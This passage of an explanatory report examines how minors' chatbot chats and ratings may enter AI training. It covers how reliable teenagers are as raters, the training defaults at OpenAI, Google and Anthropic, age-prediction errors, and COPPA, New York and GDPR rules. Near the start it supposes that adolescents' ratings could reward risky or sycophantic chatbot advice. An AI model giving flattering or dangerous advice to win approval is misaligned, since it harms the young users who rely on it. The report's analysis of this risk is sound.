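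Careless answers are a related problem. *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use* found that older adolescents rarely gave the same answer to question after question, though boys did so more often. The researchers suggest that interest in the topic may have kept the rate low.

A small number of jokers can have a large effect on ratings of dangerous answers. Suppose that 2% of adolescent raters approve of every dangerous answer as a joke, while the other 98% approve of such answers only 1% of the time. The total approval rate is then

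0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298

or about 3%, and the jokers supply two thirds of it. A developer might conclude that adolescents are three times as fond of dangerous answers as they really are. For a common preference, such as the one for a warm chatbot, the same 2% would hardly matter. Even if all of them voted against the relational chatbot, its win rate among adolescents would fall only from 82.9% to 81.2%.

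It isn't clear that adolescents are worse than adults in this respect. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their original 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. By their counts, they removed 7 of 56 Gen Z raters (13%), 8 of 36 millennials (22%) and 4 of 31 older raters (13%). The comparison is rough, partly because *GRASP* gives different age totals for the same people, but it doesn't show a higher removal rate in the youngest group.

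A developer can check for joke ratings without knowing anyone's age by looking for accounts that approve of obviously bad answers, just as survey researchers look for respondents who claim to use made-up drugs. This would be harder with ordinary chatbot users than with annotators, because most users rate too few answers to reveal a pattern.

### The missing test

There appears to be no published experiment in which minors rated risky or sycophantic chatbot answers alongside better ones. The studies above leave open whether adolescents would judge dangerous advice much as adults do, judge it more harshly, or approve of it when it comes from a chatbot they like.

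The last possibility matters because adolescents could reward risky advice without having any taste for risk. Suppose that, when the tone is the same, adolescents and adults both choose sound advice over risky advice 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. Suppose also that the sound answer is plain, the risky one is warm, and warmth increases an answer's appeal as much as it did in the study of parents and adolescents.

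| Sound but plain answer against risky but warm answer | Parents | Adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Value of sound advice (invented) | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Value of the other answer's warmth | -0.62 | -1.58 |
| Remaining gap | +0.38 | -0.58 |
| Share choosing the sound answer | 59% | 36% |

The adolescents in this example mostly choose the risky answer, although they value sound advice exactly as much as the parents do. If they supplied 10% of the ratings, the sound answer's win rate would fall from 59% to 57%. They would have to supply more than 40% for the risky answer to win, which is plausible only on subjects that interest few adults.

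The calculation assumes that the two values add up. But warmth may lose its appeal when the advice is obviously dangerous, such as to skip prescribed medicine, and keep it when the danger is subtle, as with advice to send an angry message at midnight. Researchers could test this by writing four replies to the same problem, one for each combination of warm or plain and sound or risky, and having adolescents and adults rate all four without labels. If adolescents preferred the risky reply only when it was warmer, the developer could fix the problem by comparing answers of equal warmth, without discarding the adolescents' ratings.

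## What companies do with teenagers' chats

OpenAI may train on a teenager's ChatGPT conversations unless someone turns a setting off. Google appears to leave the equivalent setting off for teenagers using its Gemini chatbot until they turn it on. Anthropic requires Claude users to be adults. Even if a user has opted out, OpenAI and Google may train on a conversation the user rates with a thumbs-up, and neither company states an exception for minors.

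### ChatGPT's changing default

The ChatGPT setting "Improve the model for everyone" lets OpenAI train on a user's conversations. A parent who links their account to a teenager's takes control of this setting. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed the setting as off by default for linked teenagers, but on 30 November its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed it as on.

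By 28 October, OpenAI had changed its description to list the setting as enabled. In between, on 18 August, the company launched a version of ChatGPT for people under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers study tools, safeguards and new alerts for parents, but not the default for training. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in any of these pages, so it may have changed the setting or only corrected the description. It also doesn't explain what happened to families who linked their accounts while the listed default was off.

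The original announcement doesn't make clear whether model training was on by default at first. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) told parents they could opt out of model training, which suggests it was on unless they acted. A screenshot in the announcement shows the setting switched on. But it also shows image generation switched off, and OpenAI's later lists say that feature is on by default, so the screenshot may show an example family's choices rather than the default settings.

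Turning the setting off may not protect everything a teenager has already written. OpenAI warns that some changes apply only to new conversations. If a 15-year-old has discussed her friends in the same chat since September and her father opts out in December, the change might not cover that chat. Voice mode also has a separate control for sharing data for training. OpenAI doesn't list that control among the settings parents manage, though they can block voice mode altogether.

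### Teenagers without a linked parent

Linking is voluntary, and either the parent or the teenager can end it. Unlinked accounts follow the general rule in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, under which training is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI gives no separate rule for users under 18. Its *Strong Teen Safety Protections* compares adult and teenage accounts on advertising, health records, web searches and other topics, but not on training. The company shows no ads to teenagers, so it does treat age as a reason to limit some commercial uses of an account.

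A 15-year-old whose ChatGPT account isn't linked to a parent's can turn off training on her conversations herself. Once the accounts are linked, she can't change that setting. She could still use temporary chats, which OpenAI doesn't train on, or unlink the accounts, but ChatGPT notifies her parent if she unlinks them. OpenAI doesn't say whether linking turns training back on if she had already turned it off.

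Teenagers can also use ChatGPT without signing in. Parents then have no account to manage, and an opt-out applies only in the browser where the user made it.

When a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's turns 18, the parent loses control of the account and the teenage safeguards end. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, other existing settings stay the same, so training presumably stays on if the parent left it on. The company notifies the user about a week in advance, and a later email may include a link for reviewing settings, but that link opens the safety settings, and the training control is under data controls. A new adult could easily miss the chance to reconsider the parent's choice about training.

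### Google's rules for different ages

When Gemini's equivalent setting, Keep Activity, is on, Google saves a user's chats and may train on them. Google says the setting is on by default "if you're 18 or over", which implies that it is off by default for 13- to 17-year-olds, though the company doesn't say so directly.

If so, Google's default is more protective than OpenAI's, but teenagers have good reasons to change it. With Keep Activity off, Gemini doesn't keep a history of new chats and can't connect to Google Docs, Google Drive or YouTube. A 16-year-old who wants help with an essay stored in Google Docs has to turn on Keep Activity, which also turns on training. Her decision would be weak evidence that she wanted to help train a model. ChatGPT users can turn training off and keep their chat history.

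Opting out also has limits for users of any age. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the settings don't stop the company from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services. If human reviewers have already read a chat, Google may keep it for up to three years, even after the user deletes it.

Children under 13 can use Gemini if a parent allows it through Family Link, Google's service for managing children's accounts. Google tells parents that Keep Activity is not available to these children. Android Authority's *Google Gemini is coming for your children* reports that Google promised not to use their chats for training. Google's general privacy notice for children's accounts doesn't mention this promise. In it, Google lists Gemini queries among the data it collects and says that it uses children's information to improve its services and develop new ones.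 This doesn't necessarily contradict the promise, since a company can improve a service without training a model.

School accounts have stronger protection at any age. Google's *The Gemini app will offer enterprise-grade data protection* states that the company doesn't train on the Gemini chats of people who use its education service, and that human reviewers don't read them. By default, OpenAI also doesn't train on chats from ChatGPT Edu, its version for educational institutions.

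These exclusions depend on the type of account, not the user's age. A 15-year-old's questions about photosynthesis may be excluded from training because she asked them on a school account, while questions she asks on her own ChatGPT account about a friend can be used. If many students divide their chats this way, a larger share of their chats used in training will be about their private lives rather than schoolwork.

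### Services that exclude minors

Anthropic's adults-only rule should reduce the number of minors in its data, but it also makes the remaining ones harder to find. A 16-year-old who uses Claude has claimed to be an adult, so a developer that relied on stated age would count her ratings as an adult's. The same problem affects any company that excludes young users.

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, took a similar step in November 2025, when it stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended chats. Such a ban limits what a company collects in future, but it doesn't remove older conversations or undo what a model has learned from them.

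Meta, by contrast, lets teenagers use its AI in many countries, and its published criteria for choosing conversations to train its AI characters don't include age. But Meta excludes minors' data from AI training in Europe, so it must have some way to separate that data.

### When a rating overrides an opt-out

The rating exception matters most for preference training. OpenAI says a parent can manage training for a linked teenager, but it doesn't exempt minors from the rule that a rating can make the whole conversation available for training despite an opt-out. A teenager whose parent has turned off training can therefore still make a conversation available with one tap, because OpenAI's parental controls have no switch for the rating buttons.

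Google's exception applies when Keep Activity is off and a user sends feedback. Google then collects the feedback and related context, including the last 24 hours of the user's chats and any files or data from connected apps in them, and may use all of this to develop its AI. Rating one Gemini answer about homework could therefore let Google use a conversation about a friend from earlier that day. A ChatGPT rating lets OpenAI use only the conversation that contains the rated answer, but that conversation may go back months.

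Google's promises to children and schools are hard to reconcile with this rule. The company tells parents that a child under 13 can mark an answer as bad, but not whether doing so lets Google train on the child's chats. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* says that users with school accounts can't add comments or attach files to a rating, which suggests that they can still rate answers. It also says that feedback includes the associated conversation. Google doesn't say whether its promise not to train on school chats still applies to a conversation that a student has rated.

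According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*, the rated conversations the company stores include any custom styles or conversation preferences, which are users' instructions to Claude about how to write. A minor using Claude against the rules might have described herself in those instructions.

| Service and user | Are chats used for training by default? | What a rating can add |
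|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 13 to 17, no linked parent | Yes, under the general rule | The entire conversation, even after an opt-out |
| ChatGPT, 13 to 17, linked parent | Yes, as listed on 30 November 2026 | The entire conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Gemini, under 13 | No, according to Google's reported promise | Not stated |
| Gemini, 13 to 17, personal account | Apparently not | Related context, including the last 24 hours of chats |
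| Gemini, school account | No | Not stated |
| Claude | Minors may not use it | The entire conversation |

There is a reasonable case for the exception. Someone who reports a bad answer usually wants the company to fix it, and staff can't do much with a thumbs-down if they can't see the answer. A 14-year-old who reports dangerous dieting advice helps other users. If the company had to ignore her report because her parents had opted out, it would lose some of the most useful information young people can give it.

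Users press the same kind of button to report a danger and to praise a flattering answer. Because very few people rate answers, an opt-out keeps nearly all of a teenager's chats out of training, but it leaves all of her ratings available. It works well to limit a company's use of her words as text to imitate, but hardly stops young people's judgments from shaping the reward. A company would need a separate rule for minors' ratings to prevent that.

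### What the Stanford study counted

King and colleagues at Stanford University analysed six developers' privacy policies and related documents, using questions based on California's privacy law. They found that four of the six appeared to train on minors' chats. The exceptions were Anthropic, which didn't allow minors to have accounts, and Microsoft, which said that it didn't train its models on minors' chats.

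This method shows what companies permit themselves to do, which can differ from what they actually do, so King and colleagues were right to write "appear". A developer may reserve the right to use teenagers' chats and then filter them out, or it may promise to exclude minors and fail to recognise them. King and colleagues also count a company that trains on a teenager's chats unless she opts out the same as one that does so only if she opts in.

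Since the study, OpenAI has given parents an opt-out, begun predicting users' ages and launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and Google has opened Gemini to children under 13. These changes give families more control, but the study's conclusion about ChatGPT still holds under OpenAI's current default settings. Whether Google trains on a minor's Gemini chats now seems to depend on the child's age, the type of account and whether anyone has rated an answer, so "trains on minors' chats" is too broad a description of Gemini.

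### How OpenAI estimates age

Any rule for minors' ratings requires a company to know which ratings come from minors. OpenAI already estimates which users are minors for other purposes. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics people talk about, the times of day they use the chatbot and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age. The system can override that age, so someone who registered as 22 may be given the version for teenagers.

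OpenAI uses the age estimate to decide which safeguards and features an account gets. It doesn't mention using the estimate to exclude anyone's chats or ratings from training. The system sorts people into only two groups, under 18 and 18 or over. If it recognises that a 10-year-old who has claimed to be an adult is under 18, it will place her in a version meant for 13- to 17-year-olds, whose chats OpenAI may use for training.

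Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or an identity document. Persona deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Minors mistaken for adults can use the same process, but they have less reason to, since proving their age would bring back the restrictions, and their parents can't do it for them. Over time, the process will probably correct a larger share of the mistakes about adults than of those about minors.

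OpenAI calls the system "not perfect" but gives no error rate on its help page. When it announced its plans in 2025, it said it would apply the teenage settings when unsure of a user's age, which should catch more minors but also flag more adults. Outside testing is limited. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit group, tried ChatGPT with a simulated teenager's account in November 2025 and found weaknesses in how it checked ages. The test took place before the version for teenagers launched, so it doesn't measure the current system.

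### What the errors would do to ratings

Suppose that a service has 100,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. If its age-detection system recognises 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it flags 9,000 minors and 4,500 adults. A third of the 13,500 flagged accounts then belong to adults, while 1,000 minors remain among the 86,500 accounts treated as adult.

The developer could also require stronger evidence before flagging an account. In the second column below, the same service catches only 70% of minors but wrongly flags just 1% of adults.

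| Invented example | Flags when unsure | Flags only when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Minors flagged | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Adults flagged | 4,500 | 900 |
| Adults' share of flagged accounts | 33% | 11% |
| Minors missed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Minors' share of unflagged accounts | 1.2% | 3.3% |

If the developer only wants to leave minors' ratings out of the reward, flagging accounts as minors' when unsure works better. Minors' share of the accounts it learns from falls from 10% to 1.2%, and it keeps 95% of the adults. Adults flagged by mistake won't notice that their ratings are ignored, whereas they would lose features if they were placed in the version for teenagers.

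A developer that wants to study what minors prefer needs the stricter system. In the earlier example, 80% of minors and 45% of adults prefer answer A. If everyone rates equally often, a system that flags accounts when unsure would get a third of its flagged ratings from adults, and A would win 68% of those ratings. With the stricter system, A would win 76%, much closer to the true 80%. Both figures assume that the flagged adults are typical, but they are probably the adults who use the chatbot most like teenagers, so their preferences may differ from those of other adults.

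The proportion of minors on the service also makes a large difference. If only 2% of accounts belonged to minors, the system that flags when unsure would catch 1,800 minors and 4,900 adults. Nearly three quarters of the flagged accounts would then belong to adults, although the system would be as accurate as before.

The minors a system misses would also matter more on some subjects than others. Suppose again that minors give 60 of every 100 ratings on school friendships. With the same error rates, the developer would remove 54 of the minors' ratings and 2 of the adults'. Minors would still supply 6 of the remaining 44, or about 14%, compared with 1.2% of accounts overall. A system that considers topics might recognise more of these minors, but it might also flag more parents and teachers, whose ratings the developer would particularly want to keep.

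OpenAI's age predictions can change as an account is used, so the system may identify a 15-year-old as a minor only after months of chats. By then, the company may have separated her earlier ratings from her account and trained on them. To exclude such ratings reliably, it would have to delay using ratings from users whose age it is unsure of.

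## American law: the children's privacy rule and data used for AI

American federal law restricts what a company may do with chats and ratings from a child under 13, but it has no comparable privacy rule for a 15-year-old. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting, using or disclosing a young child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the act and sets out the details in a rule. The FTC (2025) amended that rule and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

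In its commentary on the amendments, the FTC addresses AI training where a company gives a child's data to someone else. A company that trains its own model on its users' chats must follow more general duties, which leave it considerable discretion.

### Which chatbots the rule covers

COPPA covers services directed to children, which the FTC identifies from evidence such as their subject matter, characters, marketing and audience. It also covers general services with actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC says general services have no duty to investigate their visitors' ages.

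Google clearly has actual knowledge that some Gemini users are young children, because their parents manage their accounts through Family Link. A 10-year-old who tells ChatGPT that she is 19 is much less likely to be protected. OpenAI's age prediction may flag her as under 18, but COPPA covers only children under 13. It is harder to say whether a company has actual knowledge when a child mentions being in fourth grade in a chat that no employee reads.

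The rule therefore has the most effect on services that openly admit young children and the least on those that officially exclude them, even though age limits don't keep all young children out.

### What a parent agrees to

Consent is "verifiable" when the company makes a reasonable effort to check that the person agreeing is the child's parent. A parent can sign a form, make a card payment, talk to trained staff by phone or video, or show an identity document. The 2025 amendments added text messages, as long as the company takes a further step to confirm, such as sending a second message. A company may use this easier method only if it doesn't disclose the child's information to others, so one that trains only its own model could use it.

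The amendments also require separate consent before a company discloses a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC says in its commentary that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral.

Suppose a toy company sells a talking bear that sends children's questions to another company's model. The bear can't answer a question without sending it, so this disclosure is integral to the service. If the model's developer also wants to train on the question, the toy company needs the parent's separate consent. The company may ask for this consent at sign-up or later, but the parent must give it through a distinct action and be able to refuse disclosure for training while accepting the rest.

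If the toy company had built the model itself, no third party would be involved and the company would not need separate consent, even though the child's words and the training would be the same. The amendment therefore burdens a small firm that rents a model more than a large developer with its own chatbot.

Training is still a use of the child's information, so the company must tell parents about it and get their consent first. If parents agreed only to a homework helper and the company later decides to train on the chats, it will probably need to ask again, because the rule requires new consent for a material change. But a single consent can cover both the chatbot and the training. Parents may later refuse further use of their child's information, including for training, but the company may then, within limits, end the child's access to the chatbot.

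### Unnecessary data and indefinite storage

One of those limits, section 312.7 of the rule, bans a company from requiring a child to disclose more personal information than is reasonably necessary to take part in a game, a prize offer or another activity. The FTC treats this ban as applying even when a parent consents.

A child has to send a message to get an answer, so the company isn't demanding anything unnecessary when it collects the message. Training on the message later doesn't require the child to disclose anything more. Read literally, section 312.7 limits what a company may demand but not what it does with the information afterwards. The section would be more relevant if a chatbot made children name their school when rating an answer, or rate one answer before seeing the next.

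Some organisations wanted the FTC to go further. Mental Health America asked it to ban the use and retention of unnecessary data as well as its collection, and Common Sense Media said that companies should de-identify and aggregate most or all children's data used for machine learning. The FTC left section 312.7 unchanged and said that what is reasonably necessary depends on the facts.

The limits on storage are stricter. A company may keep a child's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which it was collected, and never indefinitely. The company must publish those purposes, its business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it.

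The FTC proposed to ban companies from keeping data for a "secondary purpose". It dropped the phrase after companies asked whether the ban would stop them from using data to improve their products. A company may keep data for several purposes, including improving its service, if it discloses them. Training on children's chats therefore seems to be allowed with notice, consent and a deletion date. The rule sets no maximum number of months, but a developer can't keep children's ratings permanently to reuse in every future reward model.

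### Is a thumbs-up personal information?

Under COPPA, a thumbs-up counts as personal information only when a company collects it from a child and combines it with something that identifies the child, such as an email address or a device number.

| What the company holds | Personal information? |
|---|---|
| A total count of thumbs-up for an answer | No |
| A thumbs-up stored with a child's email address | Yes |
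| A conversation containing a child's full name | Yes |
| A thumbs-up and a conversation with no identifying details | Probably not |
| A recording of a child's voice | Yes |

Most ratings probably start out as personal information, because a signed-in user gives them through an account. Removing the user's ID before training, as Anthropic does with rated conversations, doesn't remove the need for consent, because the company has already collected the information. Removing the ID may exempt the stored rating from the limits on retention, but not if the child has written her full name in the chat.

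The rule makes an exception for a company that collects only a persistent identifier, such as a device number, and uses it solely to support the service's internal operations. This exception is a weak basis for preference training. A developer might argue that ratings linked to a device number help it analyse how its chatbot is working, which is one of the permitted operations. But the rating itself may count as further personal information once the company links it to the device number. The exception also covers only what is necessary for the listed operations, and it is hard to describe building a new model as necessary to run the existing one.

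The rule lets a service record a child's spoken question without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to respond and deletes it immediately afterwards. A company that saves the recording for training loses this exception.

### Amazon's Alexa recordings

Amazon has offered versions of its Alexa voice assistant for children since 2018. According to the FTC, more than 800,000 children had their own profiles, and Amazon saved their requests as recordings and written transcripts. In 2023 the government sued, alleging that Amazon kept the recordings indefinitely by default and kept some of the transcripts even when parents asked it to delete the recordings.

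Amazon said it kept children's recordings partly to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The FTC noted that the recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for a Civil Case* (2023) also refers to training and improving Alexa "for all users", so the case resembles that of a general chatbot that learns from children.

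In *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, which two other FTC commissioners joined, Bedoya (2023) wrote, "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law." The statement requires companies to collect and keep children's data lawfully, but it does not oppose all training on that data.

Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, the company agreed to pay $25 million and to delete child profiles that nobody had used for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep them.

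The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), the version the parties proposed to the court, also covers models. After deleting a child's data, Amazon may not use it to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models. But Amazon may keep using any data product it made before the deletion. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *United States v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2023), the order entered that July, defines "data product" the same way.

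### WW's Kurbo app

A year earlier, the government had been stricter with WW, formerly Weight Watchers. Its Kurbo app recorded the food, activity and weight of children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the sign-up process encouraged children to claim they were over 13. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, but kept their access. Parents who signed up their children on the website saw a notice about data collection only if they clicked one link in a string of links.

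WW had to delete any data it had collected without proper notice and consent, unless it got a parent's consent afterwards. The order also required it to destroy "Affected Work Product", which *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) describes as any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with children's personal information from Kurbo. WW had 90 days to destroy them and confirm this under oath.

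The FTC had already imposed this penalty on the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and the photo app Everalbum. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, the FTC first applied it under COPPA in the Kurbo case.

| | Kurbo (2022) | Alexa (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Main allegations | Collected data without proper notice and consent, and kept it indefinitely | Kept recordings indefinitely and didn't fully carry out parents' deletion requests |
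| Civil penalty | $1.5 million | $25 million |
| Future storage | Up to a year after a child last uses the app | Until a profile has been inactive for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it |
| Existing models | Destroy any built even partly on the data | Amazon may keep using them |

The difference probably reflects what each company was accused of. WW allegedly had no right to collect much of its data, whereas the case against Amazon was mostly about how long it kept recordings and whether it deleted them. A chatbot developer that trained on young children's chats without any parental consent would look more like WW, and one that had consent but ignored deletion requests would look more like Amazon. Both cases ended in settlements, though, so neither court decided what COPPA requires for a trained model.

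### Deleting a rating from a trained model

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on a million ratings and then learns that 2,000 came from children under 13 whose parents never consented. The developer can delete those ratings from its database and leave them out of the next reward model, but the current model's parameters would still reflect them.

The developer could retrain the reward model on the other 998,000 ratings. But the chatbot has already learned from the old reward model's scores, so the developer would also have to repeat the chatbot's reinforcement learning. If the developer had used the old reward model to choose examples for later chatbots to imitate, those chatbots would carry some of its influence too.

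Under the terms proposed for Alexa, the developer could delete the 2,000 ratings and keep every existing model. The Kurbo wording, taken literally, would require it to destroy the reward model and the chatbot, because it built both partly on the children's data. That would be an extreme response to 0.2% of the ratings, and the FTC might not ask for it. But the 2,000 ratings might be a large enough share of those on a narrow subject, such as school friendships, to have changed the chatbot's answers about it.

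COPPA's definition of deletion favours the developer. A company has deleted information once it no longer holds it in a retrievable form and cannot retrieve it in the normal course of business. Nobody could ordinarily recover a child's name or rating from a reward model, but a chatbot trained to imitate her conversation might reproduce something she wrote. Deleting the stored records therefore protects a child's privacy better when the company has used only her rating than when it has used her words.

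The Data Protection Report (2025), a legal blog, points out that the FTC didn't explain what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after the data has been used to train a model, how the deletion rules apply to training data, or whether the consent requirement covers training on data collected before the amendments took effect. These gaps matter to companies because the FTC can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

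### New York's rule for teenagers

Once a user turns 13, COPPA no longer applies, and the most relevant protection comes from state law. New York's Child Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 June 2025, covers users under 18 if the company knows they are minors or if the service is primarily directed to minors. For children under 13, it adopts COPPA's standard. *The New York Child Data Protection Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the act broader than other states' recent teen privacy laws, which target services such as social media and games.

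A company needs consent to process the personal data of a 13- to 17-year-old unless the processing is strictly necessary for a permitted purpose. Those purposes include providing the product the teenager asked for, fixing technical errors and running the company's internal operations. But the act excludes research and development from internal operations, so training a new model on a teenager's chats probably requires consent. A developer might argue that training is part of the chatbot service, but Morrison Foerster warns that companies can't avoid the consent requirement by marketing unnecessary processing as part of their core product.

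Privacy Daily's *New York State's Unique Child Data Protection Act Takes Effect* (2025) reports that teenagers can give this consent themselves. The company must ask separately from any other transaction, explain that the processing isn't strictly necessary, and make refusal the most prominent option. If the teenager refuses, the company can't give them worse service for refusing and must wait a year before asking again.

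These conditions are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's training setting, which it lists as on by default for teenagers with a linked parent. A 15-year-old in New York who has never touched the setting hasn't been offered refusal as the most prominent option. Her father's decision to leave it on may not be enough either. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Attorney General Issues Guidance* (2025), the state attorney general's guidance allows parents to agree to a product on a child's behalf, but the company still needs the child's consent for any processing that isn't strictly necessary to provide it. OpenAI would need to get her consent some other way or treat New York teenagers differently.

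OpenAI's exception for rated conversations looks even weaker. A teenager who taps thumbs-up to say an answer helped hasn't necessarily given informed consent to training on the whole conversation. If she had already refused training, the company would also have to wait a year before asking again, so it could hardly treat every rating button as a new request.

Google's Keep Activity setting ties training to features such as access to Google Docs. If training requires consent, Google might have to separate the two, because New York bans companies from withholding features from teenagers who refuse.

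The act also requires a company that learns a user is a minor to delete, within 30 days, any of her personal data that it isn't processing in line with the act. If an age prediction counts as knowledge, a developer that identifies a 15-year-old after six months of chats would have to find her earlier ratings, even if they were no longer linked to her account. Data collected before she turns 18 stays protected afterwards unless she consents to further use, so turning 18 would not by itself make her old chats available for training.

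How much these duties change company practice depends on the attorney general, who can seek up to $5,000 per violation. Under the guidance, which isn't legally binding, companies' good-faith efforts will be taken into account. New York has since passed the Safe by Design Act, which will require default privacy and safety settings for minors from 1 January 2027, according to Ungovr (2026), an online guide to state laws.

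### Proposals in California and Congress

Other proposals would have regulated training more directly or extended COPPA to teenagers. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots. Earlier drafts of the bill would have required developers to get consent before training on a child's personal information, even if they did not share it.

In July 2024 the US Senate passed a bill that included COPPA 2.0, an update to the children's privacy law, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. The update would have covered users up to 16 and let teenagers consent for themselves. It would also have applied where a company's knowledge of a user's age could fairly be inferred from the circumstances. Under that test, a developer would have found it harder to use age predictions for safety features while ignoring them when choosing ratings for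 training.

The FTC can also investigate without a new law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on young people and how they use personal information from conversations. The orders did not restrict training, but the answers could show whether developers separate minors' ratings from adults', which none of them has disclosed.

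## European law: Article 8 and Meta's exclusion of minors

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people of every age, whereas COPPA's protection ends at 13. The GDPR doesn't ban training on minors' chats or ratings, but a company needs one of the legal bases in Article 6 to use personal data. For AI training, that usually means the user's consent or the company's "legitimate interests". Parents have a formal role only if the company relies on consent.

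### What Article 8 does

Article 8 of the GDPR covers only consent, not every use of children's data. It applies when a company offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent to use the child's data (GDPR.eu, *Art. 8 GDPR Conditions applicable to child's consent*). A child of 16 or over can then consent alone. For a younger child, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check this. Member states may set a lower age, down to 13. Germany has kept 16 and Sweden has chosen 13, so a 15-year-old can consent to AI training without a parent in Sweden but not in Germany.

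If the company relies on a different legal basis, Article 8 doesn't apply. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, makes this point about the British version of the GDPR, which sets the age at 13. Companies don't always need consent to use children's data, but they must meet extra conditions if they choose to rely on it. (Britain's children's code adds separate design duties.)

Consent under the GDPR has to be an active choice, so a training setting that is on by default doesn't count as consent. A company that uses one needs another legal basis, usually legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f). That basis lets a company use personal data where necessary for its own or someone else's legitimate interests, unless the person's interests or rights outweigh them, "in particular where the data subject is a child". The GDPR doesn't define a child, but regulators generally treat everyone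 under 18 as one.

This has some odd results. A company relying on legitimate interests might lawfully use a 10-year-old's data without asking her parents, if it could show that her interests didn't outweigh its own. The same company might have no right to use a 17-year-old's data without her consent, although she is old enough to give it.

### The test for a 16-year-old's rating

Suppose the girl whose friend has stopped answering is 16 and lives in Germany. She has written about the friendship in the same chat for two months, and she gives the latest advice a thumbs-up. The developer wants to train a reward model on her rating without asking for consent.

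A developer that relied on legitimate interest to train on minors' data would have to pass a three-step test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, sets out how they should apply the test to AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion mentions children only briefly and has no separate test for them.

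The developer first needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. This step should be easy, since the EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot to assist users. But a phrase like "improving our services" may be too vague, because the EDPB expects developers to give regulators some detail about the model's type and purpose.

The second step, necessity, requires that using the girl's data serve the purpose and that there be no less intrusive way to achieve it. The result depends heavily on the purpose. Suppose the developer has a million ratings, of which minors gave 50,000. If it only wants a better chatbot in general, it could leave those out and train on the other 950,000. But if it wants better advice on school friendships, and minors gave 6,000 of the 10,000 ratings on that subject, leaving them out would remove most of the relevant ratings, and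 adults' ratings might not be a good substitute. A developer that wants to use minors' ratings has a stronger case if its purpose is to serve minors.

The alternative may not need to work equally well. The EDPB tells regulators to look for less intrusive options that work "just as effectively", but it also quotes an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice who thought, in a case about a German register of foreign residents, that an adequate alternative was enough. If regulators applied that standard to chatbots, the developer might have to settle for paid annotators' judgments of invented conversations about school.

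Necessity also limits how much data the developer can take. Training a reward model requires the rated answer and enough of the chat to make sense of it, which is unlikely to mean two months of messages. OpenAI's and Google's rules for rated answers both let the company take more than this training requires, though staff investigating a dangerous answer might have good reason to take more.

The third step is to weigh the developer's interest against the girl's. Regulators consider how private the data is, how much of it the company uses, whether the person is a child and what she could reasonably expect. The EDPB says that mentioning a use of data in a privacy policy doesn't prove that users expected it. It also distinguishes between using people's data to tailor the service to them and using it to change the service for all customers. A 16-year-old who presses thumbs-up may expect better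 answers for herself, but she probably doesn't expect to help decide how the chatbot advises adults.

The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment against Meta in which the Court of Justice called it "doubtful" that product improvement could override users' interests, particularly a child's. But that case involved data about people's activity across other websites and apps, on a scale users couldn't have expected. Training on one rated conversation is much less intrusive, so the judgment gives developers reason to be cautious but doesn't prohibit such training.

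A developer can improve its chances with safeguards that go beyond what the law already requires. The EDPB suggests, for example, replacing names with false ones, waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, and letting people opt out unconditionally before training starts.

| | Hard to justify | Easier to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Improving our services" | Learning which advice helps 16- and 17-year-olds |
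| Data | The whole two-month chat | The rated answer and the messages needed to understand it, with names replaced |
| Information | A line in the privacy policy | A short explanation when she rates |
| Choice | A setting she may never find | An unconditional opt-out before training starts |

The version on the right has a reasonable chance of passing, but the one on the left would probably fail. These are predictions, because no court or regulator appears to have published a decision on a minor's chatbot rating.

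### Changing the purpose

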